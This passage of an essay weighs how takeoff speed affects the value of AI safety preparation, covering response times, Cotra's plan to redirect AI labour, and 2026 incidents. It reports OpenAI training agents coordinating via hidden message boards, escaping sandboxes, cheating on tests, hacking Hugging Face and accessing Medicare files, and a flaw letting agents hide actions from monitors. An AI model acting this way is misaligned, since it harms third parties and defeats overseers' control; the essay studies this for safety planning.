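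Moving a company's people to safety work takes weeks or months. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers too, and stopped developing most new product features. Teams could return to their previous work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had done by early summer, two or three months after the effort began. In the same period, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt them, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

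These figures measure when the work was finished, and some of the benefit must have come sooner. A company in an emergency might also move faster. On the other hand, Anthropic's management had decided on the change and controlled the staff involved, which would not be true of a government trying to redirect a company. Computing power does not need retraining, so it could in principle be switched to new tasks faster than people. Cotra nevertheless expected strong resistance to any sudden change of direction in a large corporation, and hoped that companies would raise safety's share of their computing power in steps.

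Grantmaking has a similar delay. Cotra said that a grant at Open Philanthropy usually began with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval. She said that committing a billion dollars to one area of work might need a different process, which nobody had yet designed. A fund reserved for takeoff would therefore be little use in the first weeks unless someone already had the authority to spend it.

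New laws usually take years. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay on the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, points out that governments usually regulate in response to events and then need time to draft, approve and implement the rules. The EU's AI Act took three years and three months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025. A legislature that began a similar law on the first day of an intermediate takeoff would still be working on it when the takeoff ended. An emergency statute can pass much sooner than a broad law that many governments must agree on, but lawmakers need a text ready to vote on. A treaty also needs each state's consent.

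| Preparation | Time needed to use it | Example | In a two-week takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security already installed and methods in routine use | None | Anthropic's block on outbound traffic | Works where it covers the danger |
| Threshold with a fixed response | About an hour to several days | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Works if the monitor detects the danger and staff obey the rule |
| Moving staff and computing power to safety | Weeks to about three months | Anthropic's 150 engineers | Has barely begun |
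| New law or treaty | Years | EU AI Act | No use |

People can shorten these times before takeoff starts. A legislature could pass a law now that obliges companies to pause when a model crosses a stated threshold. The years of negotiation would then be over before takeoff, and only the hours or days needed to apply the threshold would fall during it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting to design new institutions early. It also recommends improving people's understanding of the coming problems so that they need less time to catch up when decisions are due. Inspectors who already know how an AI company works might need a week inside it instead of a month.

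### The least time that Cotra's plan needs

Cotra proposes using AI systems, once they can automate AI research, to protect society from the more powerful systems that will follow. She told her interviewer that three things would have to be true for this to work. AI must become capable enough to transform safety research before it becomes uncontrollable or creates unacceptable risks. People must be able to notice that this period is approaching. And the period must last at least six months or a year, even if nobody makes a drastic effort to slow AI down.

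She said the plan would fail if AI instead went from some threshold of general ability to extreme superintelligence within days or weeks, and that people probably wouldn't notice before it was too late. She didn't consider six months comfortable either, and thought twelve months was "just not enough time" to get everything in order. She would have preferred to stretch a one-year transition to ten years or more.

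The second condition adds to the time required because noticing is slow. Cotra wanted companies to publish their highest internal test scores every three months, including scores for unreleased models. If a takeoff is equally likely to begin on any day between two reports, a two-week takeoff has about a 15 per cent chance of including a report. In a six-month takeoff, the first report would come after a month and a half on average, leaving four and a half months. If people need six months after the first sign, the takeoff has to last about seven and a half months.

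A report might not persuade anyone, either. Cotra doubted that test scores alone would raise the alarm, since models keep reaching the top of one set of tests and moving on to a harder one. She thought the clearest signal would be a company observing that it was making discoveries faster than before, though this would come very late. She also expected that raising the alarm would take a public argument across society, like the weeks of argument that followed Joe Biden's poor performance in a 2024 presidential debate and led to his leaving the race. If takeoff lasted only weeks, an argument that long would use up all the available time. A company can apply a rule to its own systems without waiting for the public to agree, which is much of the rule's advantage in a short takeoff.

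Cotra's plan could also fail in a takeoff of six months or a year. The AI systems might be extremely good at AI research but poor at everything else, even closely related work such as safety research. People would then know that takeoff had started but have no useful help from AI while it continued. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that such narrow systems wouldn't be dangerous in themselves, since they couldn't seize power or invent weapons. Cotra replied that they might still find a new design or training method that produced a general superintelligence very quickly. People would then have had months of warning, but only days or weeks in which AI could help with protection.

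Wiblin raised the related danger that AI might become able to cause harm before it can devise a defence. For example, a specialised model might design new viruses well before any model understands medicine and society well enough to plan countermeasures. Stockpiles are useful in that case because people can hand them out without a capable AI. The six-month minimum therefore applies to one ambitious plan, not to a stockpile, a block on outbound traffic or a one-hour pause rule.

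### Why the window can close before takeoff ends

All these times have to fit inside the window, which may be shorter than the takeoff. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could come years before any AI controls the world, and years before conventional milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AI.

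In one of his three examples, a company has confined a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The AI that eventually wins might take years to conquer the world, but the outcome is settled once it is too late to convince the developers. An agreement among developers would have to exist before then, because they could not negotiate one in time.

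His other examples don't involve a fast takeoff. Weak, narrow AI systems might spread through the economy and become so profitable that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down, even though their abilities are improving faster than the methods for making them safe. Or AI might become good at persuasion before it is good at anything else, and damage public debate so badly that governments and AI projects no longer take the risks seriously. In that last case, the chance to act could be lost before takeoff starts, and a ten-year takeoff would leave no more room for new measures than a ten-day one.

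The relation is easy to write down. Let *S* be the time at which people notice what is happening, *R* the point of no return and *u* the time needed to use a preparation, with *S* and *R* both measured from the start of takeoff. The preparation can help only if

*u* ≤ *R* − *S*

Suppose a takeoff lasts two years, people notice it in month 5, and the point of no return comes in month 9. In the four months between, a company would barely have time to complete a three-month transfer of engineers. Cotra's plan would have too little time, even though the takeoff lasts four times as long as her minimum. Now suppose a takeoff lasts two weeks, an automatic monitor detects it on the first day, and the point of no return comes on day 10. There would still be plenty of time to apply a rule that takes an hour.

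Preparation can also change *S* and *R*. Better monitoring makes *S* earlier, while stronger security or an enforceable pause may make *R* later. Kokotajlo added that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. *R* would then be a range of dates, and a preparation that came into use late in that range would still help, but less than if it had come into use early.

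### Whether finished work counts most

Technical safety researchers have a strong objection to the premise that preparation matters most if takeoff takes months to a few years. In a takeoff of days nobody can begin anything new, so the scarcity of safety work that Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed to would be most extreme, and finished work should matter most. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* adds that preparing for a fast takeoff is simpler because researchers only have to solve technical problems, while those preparing for a slow one also have to predict which problems industry will notice and solve for itself.

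The objection is right that preparation is needed, but a finished method must also suit a system its designers have never seen, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledged that work done today might not. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes an example from Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. A few years before the essay, the likely route to advanced AI seemed to be agents that learned from scratch by playing games. Such agents would have known little about human values, so researchers would have had to create a suitable goal for them and probably also teach them what people care about. Large language models instead learn a great deal about human preferences from their training text, so a method for teaching values to an agent that knew little about them would have been designed for the wrong system. Leike thought this change made alignment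 easier, but the next change might not.

Methods can fail on systems much closer to the ones they were built for. Anthropic reported after the 2026 incidents that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has also had to develop its tools for detecting reward hacking with each generation of models. By the spring of 2026 it was producing new training environments faster than those tools and human reviewers could check them.

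A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose that takeoff passes through five generations of AI, and that a finished method has a chance *q* of still working after each step if nobody repairs it. In a takeoff of days there is no time for repairs, so the method works to the end with probability *q*^5. In a year-long takeoff, suppose that engineers can always repair it, but that there is only a 72 per cent chance that people still need it, as in the simple model. The method's leverage is then 0.72 in the longer takeoff, and in the shorter one it depends on *q*:

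| Chance of surviving each generation (*q*) | Leverage in a takeoff of days | Leverage in a year-long takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.94. The objection succeeds for methods more durable than that, but for less durable ones the work still does the most good in a year-long takeoff. These numbers are invented, and the 0.72 should be lower because repairs won't always succeed. Still, Anthropic's experience with its monitoring tools suggests that a method for detecting particular kinds of bad behaviour would often have a *q* below 0.94.

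Security depends less on how an AI works inside. A block on outbound traffic applies equally to a language model and to an agent that learned from games. But the block weakens as AI systems get better at breaking through it. In the July incident, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. So the best candidates for a very fast takeoff are measures that leave an AI little to attack, such as removing a network connection.

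A very fast takeoff leaves too little time for plans that begin only when takeoff does. A company can't retrain its engineers in days, a legislature can't negotiate a major law in weeks, and Cotra's plan to put AI systems to work on protection needs at least half a year. Installed security, stockpiles and automatic responses still work in a two-week takeoff if they cover the right danger, as do laws already in force that require them. Finished alignment methods need no time either, but whether they help depends on how well they suit the systems that takeoff produces. Thresholds that rely on human judgement probably help only if takeoff lasts at least a few days. In a takeoff of a few hours, the people on call might still be deciding whether the alarm was real.

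## Slow takeoffs: whether society would improvise a solution

The argument that preparation matters most in intermediate takeoffs assumes that, in a takeoff of ten or thirty years, somebody would usually solve the problem without preparation. The simple model's low estimate of leverage for ten-year takeoffs depends on this assumption.

### Why society might cope

If AI improves slowly, systems too weak to threaten humanity will show many of the faults that would be disastrous in stronger ones. A company whose AI assistant deceives customers or deletes their files will lose business until it fixes the problem. For this reason, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a slow takeoff to bring a great deal of industrial work on alignment, as he wrote in his 2022 post *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. Public concern would add more people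 and money, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it might make the total hundreds of times larger.

Shlegeris still saw value in early work. He compared working on safety now to collaborating with the far more numerous researchers who will one day have to align powerful systems, and who may be careless in some ways or fail to plan ahead in others. On this view, early researchers should work out which parts of the problem their successors will neglect, and work on those.

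He applied this to three well-known proposals. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In iterated distillation and amplification, people use the current AI system to help them train the next. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would try simple versions of all three without prompting, since anyone who relies on AI to answer questions will also use it to check a newer AI. The people who proposed these methods had mostly worked out how far the methods could go. He was less sure that companies would use them to their limits.

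As a rough estimate of how much his advice helps, suppose that twenty problems need solving and industry will solve eighteen of them in a slow takeoff. A researcher who picks a problem at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking one that industry would miss. A researcher whose forecasts are right half the time has a 50 per cent chance, which makes the same effort five times as valuable. If takeoff is shorter and industry solves only four of the twenty, the random choice is right 80 per cent of the time and forecasting adds little. So even if early work matters little on average in a slow takeoff, it can matter a great deal on a few problems, though people have to identify them years ahead. Shlegeris's three examples suggest that this is hard, because able researchers had chosen methods that he thought others would have found.

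In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert gave a more general reason to expect a strong response. He argued that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Others predicted that resources would run out, or that computers would fail in 2000 because many stored the year as two digits. Schubert thought most such cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination.

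He called the expectation that people will stumble into disaster "sleepwalk bias" and suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than reasoning about what people will do to stop it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says "there will be a disaster" often means that there will be one unless somebody acts, and a confident prediction may prompt people to prevent the disaster.

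Schubert offered this only as one reason for less pessimism, which other reasons might outweigh. He also noted that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating. If the people who worry about AI stop working on the problem because they expect society to cope, it becomes less likely to cope. So some of the improvisation the argument relies on may come from people who prepared.

Readers of the essay raised a harder problem, which is that nobody has a representative sample of past warnings. One listed disasters that people foresaw but failed to prevent, including the Second World War and the ruin of major fisheries. Another doubted that the peaceful end of the Cold War, which surprised nearly everyone, was a case of people foreseeing a danger and avoiding it. The Y2K bug was also unusually easy to deal with because everybody knew the date and the cause, and each company could test its own repair.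 Slow takeoffs would have no agreed date, and a repair to an AI system may be much harder to test.

Some of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking concern whether people see the disaster in time, and others concern whether they can act once they have seen it.

### Whether people would see the problem

One commenter on Shlegeris's post agreed that a slow takeoff would produce faults in weaker systems, but expected developers to train those systems to conceal them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones, so an answer that only looks right is rewarded as much as one that is right. Customers also avoid products with visible faults, so the most successful systems would tend to be those whose faults are hardest to see. On this view, the danger would never look much more obvious than it does now.

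A defender of Shlegeris's view pointed out that people had noticed Facebook's newsfeed optimizing for clicks in ways they disliked. The defender expected people to notice slight misalignment in other AI products too, especially after a few small catastrophes. The critic replied that companies fix this kind of fault because users complain about it. A feed that shows people only opinions they already hold pleases each of them, so Facebook had less reason to change it. Even that fault was visible to outsiders, who put pressure on the company. The critic was most worried about faults that nobody traces to the feed. There is no well-known example of such a fault, which makes the objection hard to refute but also leaves it with little direct evidence.

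OpenAI has since published some indirect evidence. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that, in a publication of 3 December, the company acknowledged that more powerful models may recognise an artificial test and change their behaviour. A model can therefore pass a safety test and behave differently in real use. Repeated tests also cover only known risks. But OpenAI had found in another study that models which reason more about how they are being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so those tests made the models look worse than they were.

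Society also has to recognise a real solution when it finds one. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that without a mature science of how AI systems work, building a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones would be prohibitively difficult. If so, a hundred times as much safety work might produce a hundred times as many proposals without a better way to choose among them. It also argues that most research on directing AI probably makes AI more capable, so the extra work could bring the danger closer.

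Optimists answer that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge, so long as no single new model gains a decisive advantage. That condition is more likely to hold in a slow takeoff. But how much people learn depends on the kind of fault. People can test whether a sealed environment leaks by trying to get out of it, but they have no equally direct test of whether an AI would still behave well if it were strong enough to ignore its developers. Fixes also may not carry over to new systems. A company could make a self-driving car safe with a thousand small adjustments, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, and learn almost nothing that helps with a more general AI.

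Slow change may also fail to alarm people. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that existing trends and incentives could be enough for people to lose their influence over the systems that run society, even without a single transformative advance in AI or an openly hostile AI. For example, if a government came to draw nearly all its taxes from companies run by AI, it would need its citizens' work less and have less reason to listen to them, yet no single year would look like an emergency. People might notice only after the point of no return, however many decades the takeoff lasted. The need for preparation would then stay high in long takeoffs, as it does in the simple model when improvisation has a ceiling.

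According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such accounts share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Schubert distrusted this kind of extrapolation because voters and trade unions might react long before the trend reached its end. This is a good reply, though it is stronger for harms that large groups feel directly, such as losing their jobs, than for a slow loss of political influence. But Kulveit and colleagues also thought that prevention would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major interventions based on new fundamental research. If they are right about the research, a society that reacts late could not simply improvise a solution, because it would lack the knowledge.

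### Whether people could act in time

People may see a problem clearly and still run out of time. If takeoff lasts ten years and the necessary research takes eleven, the research will finish too late, and adding researchers can't fully make up for the missing year. Every developer able to build a dangerous system must then accept the solution and use it, and acceptance can be slow. Scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics, despite strong evidence for both.

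Another obstacle is the extra time, money and computing power needed to build a safe AI instead of an unsafe one that can do the same tasks, which safety researchers call the "alignment tax". If the tax is 1 per cent, most companies might accept it to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. They are much less likely to accept a hundredfold increase in computing power and three more years of testing. Slow takeoffs probably involve more developers in closer competition, and more of them would have to accept the tax. Early research that lowers the tax could therefore be valuable in a slow takeoff, even if companies would have found a solution with a higher tax by themselves.

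The essay *Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs* uses fiction to question whether time to think would be enough. In the computer game Factorio, a player stranded on an inhabited planet builds mines and factories to get home. The essay's author tried to harm the inhabitants as little as possible and gave up an oil field because it was in the middle of their colony. But an iron mine near their territory provoked repeated attacks, and destroying a small encampment began to look convenient and even merciful. In the novel *Accelerando*, humanity's successors agree to leave Earth alone while they dismantle the other rocky planets. Some decades later, they apologize and use up Earth too.

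The author argues that even a moderate takeoff, with time to work things out, would not be reassuring, because the stronger party may keep finding reasons to take what it wants. A game and a novel are weak evidence about how institutions behave, and neither story includes a court or a treaty that could restrain the stronger party. But they expose a gap in the case for improvisation. The game's inhabitants noticed the danger and fought back, but their attacks made a stronger player more tempted to destroy them. If AI systems or the companies that own them become much more powerful than everyone else, more public attention may not be enough to restrain them.

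### What happened in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 are a first, partial test of the case for improvisation. As that case predicts, relatively weak systems misbehaved, and the public and governments responded.

OpenAI did not heed the earliest signs. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a message for other agents in a shared internal service on 12 May. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent this. An internal team saw such behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a security problem in July did not know how significant the behaviour was. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. The security team closed a known weakness, and OpenAI had rebuilt the service by 8 July, incidentally erasing the agents' messages. That same day, agents regained access to the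 internet and set up a new message board.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Sixty-nine days had passed since the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

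The agents' written reasoning was legible, and some of them discussed in it whether the attack was authorised, so concealment does not explain this failure. OpenAI had software that reads such reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Shlegeris's expectation that weaker systems would reveal their faults held up well here, although OpenAI was slow to look at the evidence.

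Once the attack was public, responses came quickly.

| Date | Response | Days after OpenAI traced the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 1 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in one kind of training | 29 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish reports | 37 |
| 10 September | News breaks of a US senator's investigation of OpenAI | 52 |
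| 12 September | Anthropic commits to admitting embedded outside evaluators | 54 |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord | 71 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI, which announces its first embedded assessors | 119 |

The two outside organisations were Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis ran to 91 pages and that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July. Their review therefore didn't cover the missed warnings of May and June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment on evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and the companies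 can't be forced to follow it.

A coalition of 15 US states also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their security incidents, Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. US Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

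This was fast for governments, but perhaps not fast enough for an intermediate takeoff. If a six-month takeoff had begun on the day OpenAI traced the attack, the voluntary accord would have come almost two-fifths of the way through it, and the first embedded assessors about two-thirds. In a ten-year takeoff, the same delays would hardly matter.

The table also leaves out a case that took longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, twelve weeks later. The attack on Hugging Face became public within days because the company noticed it and disclosed it.

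### Whether the response solved anything

OpenAI did fix a good deal after July. It isolated its test environments more strictly, extended its monitoring and moved staff to security and alignment. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

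But on 20 September, after these changes had begun, an agent in a training run reached the internet again. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim. If California is right, and the alert was serious enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply, the company had improved at noticing trouble far more than at stopping it.

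OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which let them escape their environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors detecting them. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 73 days after it traced the July attack.

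Those 73 days included two pauses and a large engineering effort at a rich company, yet tests near the end still found ways out. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed Control Room, a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

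On 1 September, 43 days after tracing the attack, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach its Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Improvisation has to catch up with a growing problem, and defences that were good enough for July's models might not have been good enough for September's.

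The full number of incidents also took months to emerge. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported a small number of other cases in which its models had used publicly exposed credentials. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly reported only 27. These figures count different things, and 80 losses of control would not mean 80 successful attacks. Still, a society needs to know what has gone wrong to improvise a solution, and here the company that had the problem also had most of the information about it.

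The official responses have so far changed the rules less than their number suggests. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its systems and test them securely, along with a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The order would matter far more, but the state must first win its case. The embedded assessors may do more in the short run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors, and they are to examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring.

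### How far the incidents can be generalised

Part of the 2026 response drew on earlier preparation, so its speed overstates what improvisation alone can do. METR could investigate quickly because it had already done similar work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating AI companies had given it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored those models. OpenAI had built its monitoring software before July and only had to extend it. If nobody had prepared, it would probably have taken longer to find out what happened, though nobody can say how much.

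The harm was also small and reversible. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI could lock the main model away, and nothing in its account suggests that the model resisted. A larger incident might involve systems that hide their intentions or have copied themselves to computers their developer doesn't control. Finding the cause would then take longer, and a pause by the developer might not stop them.

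The incidents also don't show how companies would behave if safety measures put them at a much greater disadvantage. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, but a serious alignment problem might require a pause of a year or more while rivals kept training. The company acknowledged that the September pause hurt it competitively. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders later proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass people, partly so that careful developers would not fall behind.

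A worse incident might also provoke a much stronger response than the one in 2026, as Schubert would expect. Governments that settled for a voluntary accord after an attack on one company might pass binding laws after an attack on a hospital system or a power grid. But more alarm helps only if somebody knows what to do. The remedies in 2026 were mostly familiar, such as better isolation and wider monitoring, and companies could adopt them in weeks. We can learn little from the incidents about a problem whose solution nobody has found, or about a slow loss of influence that never produces an attack to disclose.

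## How AI labour during takeoff changes the value of earlier work

People directed the repairs of 2026, although OpenAI also used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. During takeoff, AI systems might do most of the research, including the search for new solutions. They could then do more safety work in a few months than people had done in all the years before. Some earlier work would hardly matter after that, but work that AI systems couldn't help much without would matter more.

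### The plan to redirect AI labour

Cotra's plan, which needs a window of at least six months, would start once AI had automated most AI research. By default, companies would use nearly all the new labour to make better AI. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she proposed using as much of it as possible for protection instead. Some AI systems would study how to keep their successors honest and controllable. Others would patch software flaws before attackers found them, work on detecting and treating new diseases, or help rival governments find agreements both could accept. Each generation of AI would help people manage the risks of the next. Cotra found some version of this idea in the safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

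The plan is compatible with a pause. Companies could put any share of AI labour into further AI progress, from almost all of it on the default path to none in a full pause. The plan also gives people a way to use the time a pause provides.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, described the same strategy as a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make stronger AI safe, measure its risks and hold back its development. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or slow it down.

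Carlsmith thought the best time to use AI labour for safety work would be a "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to transform that work but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. People would have to reach that stage, stay in it as long as possible, and get a great deal of useful safety work out of the systems. Better security and monitoring would widen the sweet spot, because people could then safely use more capable systems. But he wasn't sure the sweet spot exists. AI might become able to overpower people before it became much help to them, or pass through the useful stage too quickly for anyone to benefit.

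Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, object that under the plan, developers would have to align an AI before they could rely on its help with alignment. In a second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith answers that people first need only get trustworthy work from systems about as good at alignment research as the best human experts, which he thinks is probably much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Those systems could then help with the harder task.

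Cotra's version doesn't assume that the systems are trustworthy even at that level, so people would check the systems' work and limit what they could do. She accepted that a hostile AI would have reason to sabotage other work as well as alignment research. For example, an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon would do poor work on vaccines. So the rest of the plan can't begin until there are methods of getting honest work from an AI that might be hostile.

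### How much labour would go to safety

Cotra thought the plan would most likely fail because companies would redirect too little AI labour to safety. She guessed that a company with AI systems equal to 100,000 very able people might have only 100 of them working on safety. That might be more safety researchers than the company had before, but it is only 0.1 per cent of its AI labour, and the other 99.9 per cent would be making the problem harder.

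Her reason was that a company that moved much of its AI labour to safety could fall behind competitors that didn't. According to a summary of the interview, 80000_Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026), no company had committed to a particular share. Wiblin suggested that companies could all agree to spend half of their computing power on safety, but Cotra expected such a contract to run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research and inspectors expert enough to tell whether a team was doing it.

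OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after 7 August the company allowed its Astra model to run only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power that the analysed training work devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The figures don't separate out safety research, which may have been some of that other work. But they suggest that restricting a dangerous model doesn't in itself move labour to safety, because researchers soon find other uses for the processors. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that at about the same time OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, which would bind rivals too.

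The amount of safety work that AI systems do in the window is

*A* = *N* × *s* × *W*

where *N* is the number of human experts they are equivalent to, *s* is the share of them working on safety, and *W* is the length of the window in years. With *N* at 100,000 and a window of one year, Cotra's 0.1 per cent gives 100 researcher-years, and a share of 10 per cent gives 10,000.

Giving safety a larger share of AI labour (*s*) may also lengthen the window (*W*). If taking labour away from capability research slowed it in proportion, a developer that moved half of its AI labour to safety would stretch a one-year window to two years and get 100,000 researcher-years of safety work. This is the most favourable case, since halving the labour would probably slow progress by less than half, and the window wouldn't lengthen at all if a rival kept going at full speed.

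### Work that AI replaces and work that AI needs

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses drug discovery to show how AI labour can overtake earlier work. If AI will soon make the search for drugs far faster, searching for candidates by hand today is replaceable work: it helps only until that AI arrives, after which its results would be a tiny fraction of what AI was producing. Complementary work makes AI labour more useful or available sooner. The paper's examples include collecting good data for training AI on a subject, breaking a problem into well-defined questions, and building the software that lets AI systems work on that problem.

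Suppose people do 2,000 researcher-years of replaceable safety work before takeoff. If 0.1 per cent of AI labour goes to safety, AI systems would take 20 years to repeat that work, so it would make up 95 per cent of all safety work done by the end of a one-year window. If 10 per cent goes to safety, AI systems would repeat the earlier work in about ten weeks, and it would make up 17 per cent of the total.

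Now suppose people can do another 100 researcher-years of work before takeoff. They could spend it on more replaceable research or on making AI labour 10 per cent more productive. The table shows how much each choice would add to total safety work. Like the numbers above, the 10 per cent is invented.

| Share of AI labour on safety | Window | AI researcher-years | Gain from more replaceable work | Gain from more productive AI labour |
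|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 year | 100 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3 years | 300 | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1 year | 1,000 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6 months | 5,000 | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 1 year | 10,000 | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 3 years | 30,000 | 0.3% | 9.4% |

If a larger share of AI labour goes to safety, or the window is longer, replaceable work becomes less valuable and complementary work more valuable. Someone who shares Cotra's pessimism about the share therefore has a reason to keep doing ordinary safety research now, since the AI labour that would overtake it may never be used for safety. Someone who expects companies to keep their promises should prefer complementary work.

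The simple model of leverage gives a similar result for replaceable work. AI labour greatly speeds up improvisation, which lowers the peak in leverage and moves it to a shorter takeoff.

The value of complementary work can have its own peak at a particular takeoff length. Suppose that unprepared safety teams need six months to get AI systems working on the problem, because they have to write tests, build secure environments and get permission to use the models. Suppose also that preparation cuts this to one month, and that a tenth of the AI labour works on safety once they are set up.

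| Window | Safety work without preparation (researcher-years) | Safety work with preparation (researcher-years) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 3 months | 2,000 | 3,700 | 83% |
| 6 months | 2,000 | 6,200 | 208% |
| 1 year | 7,000 | 11,200 | 60% |
| 3 years | 27,000 | 31,200 | 15% |
| 10 years | 97,000 | 101,200 | 4% |

The proportional gain is greatest when the window lasts as long as unprepared teams would take to get started. In a one-month window even prepared teams are too late, and in a ten-year window the five months that unprepared teams lose hardly matter. This supports the argument that preparation matters most in intermediate takeoffs, provided somebody assigns AI labour to safety. If safety received 0.1 per cent of that labour, the same preparation would add only 2 per cent in a six-month window.

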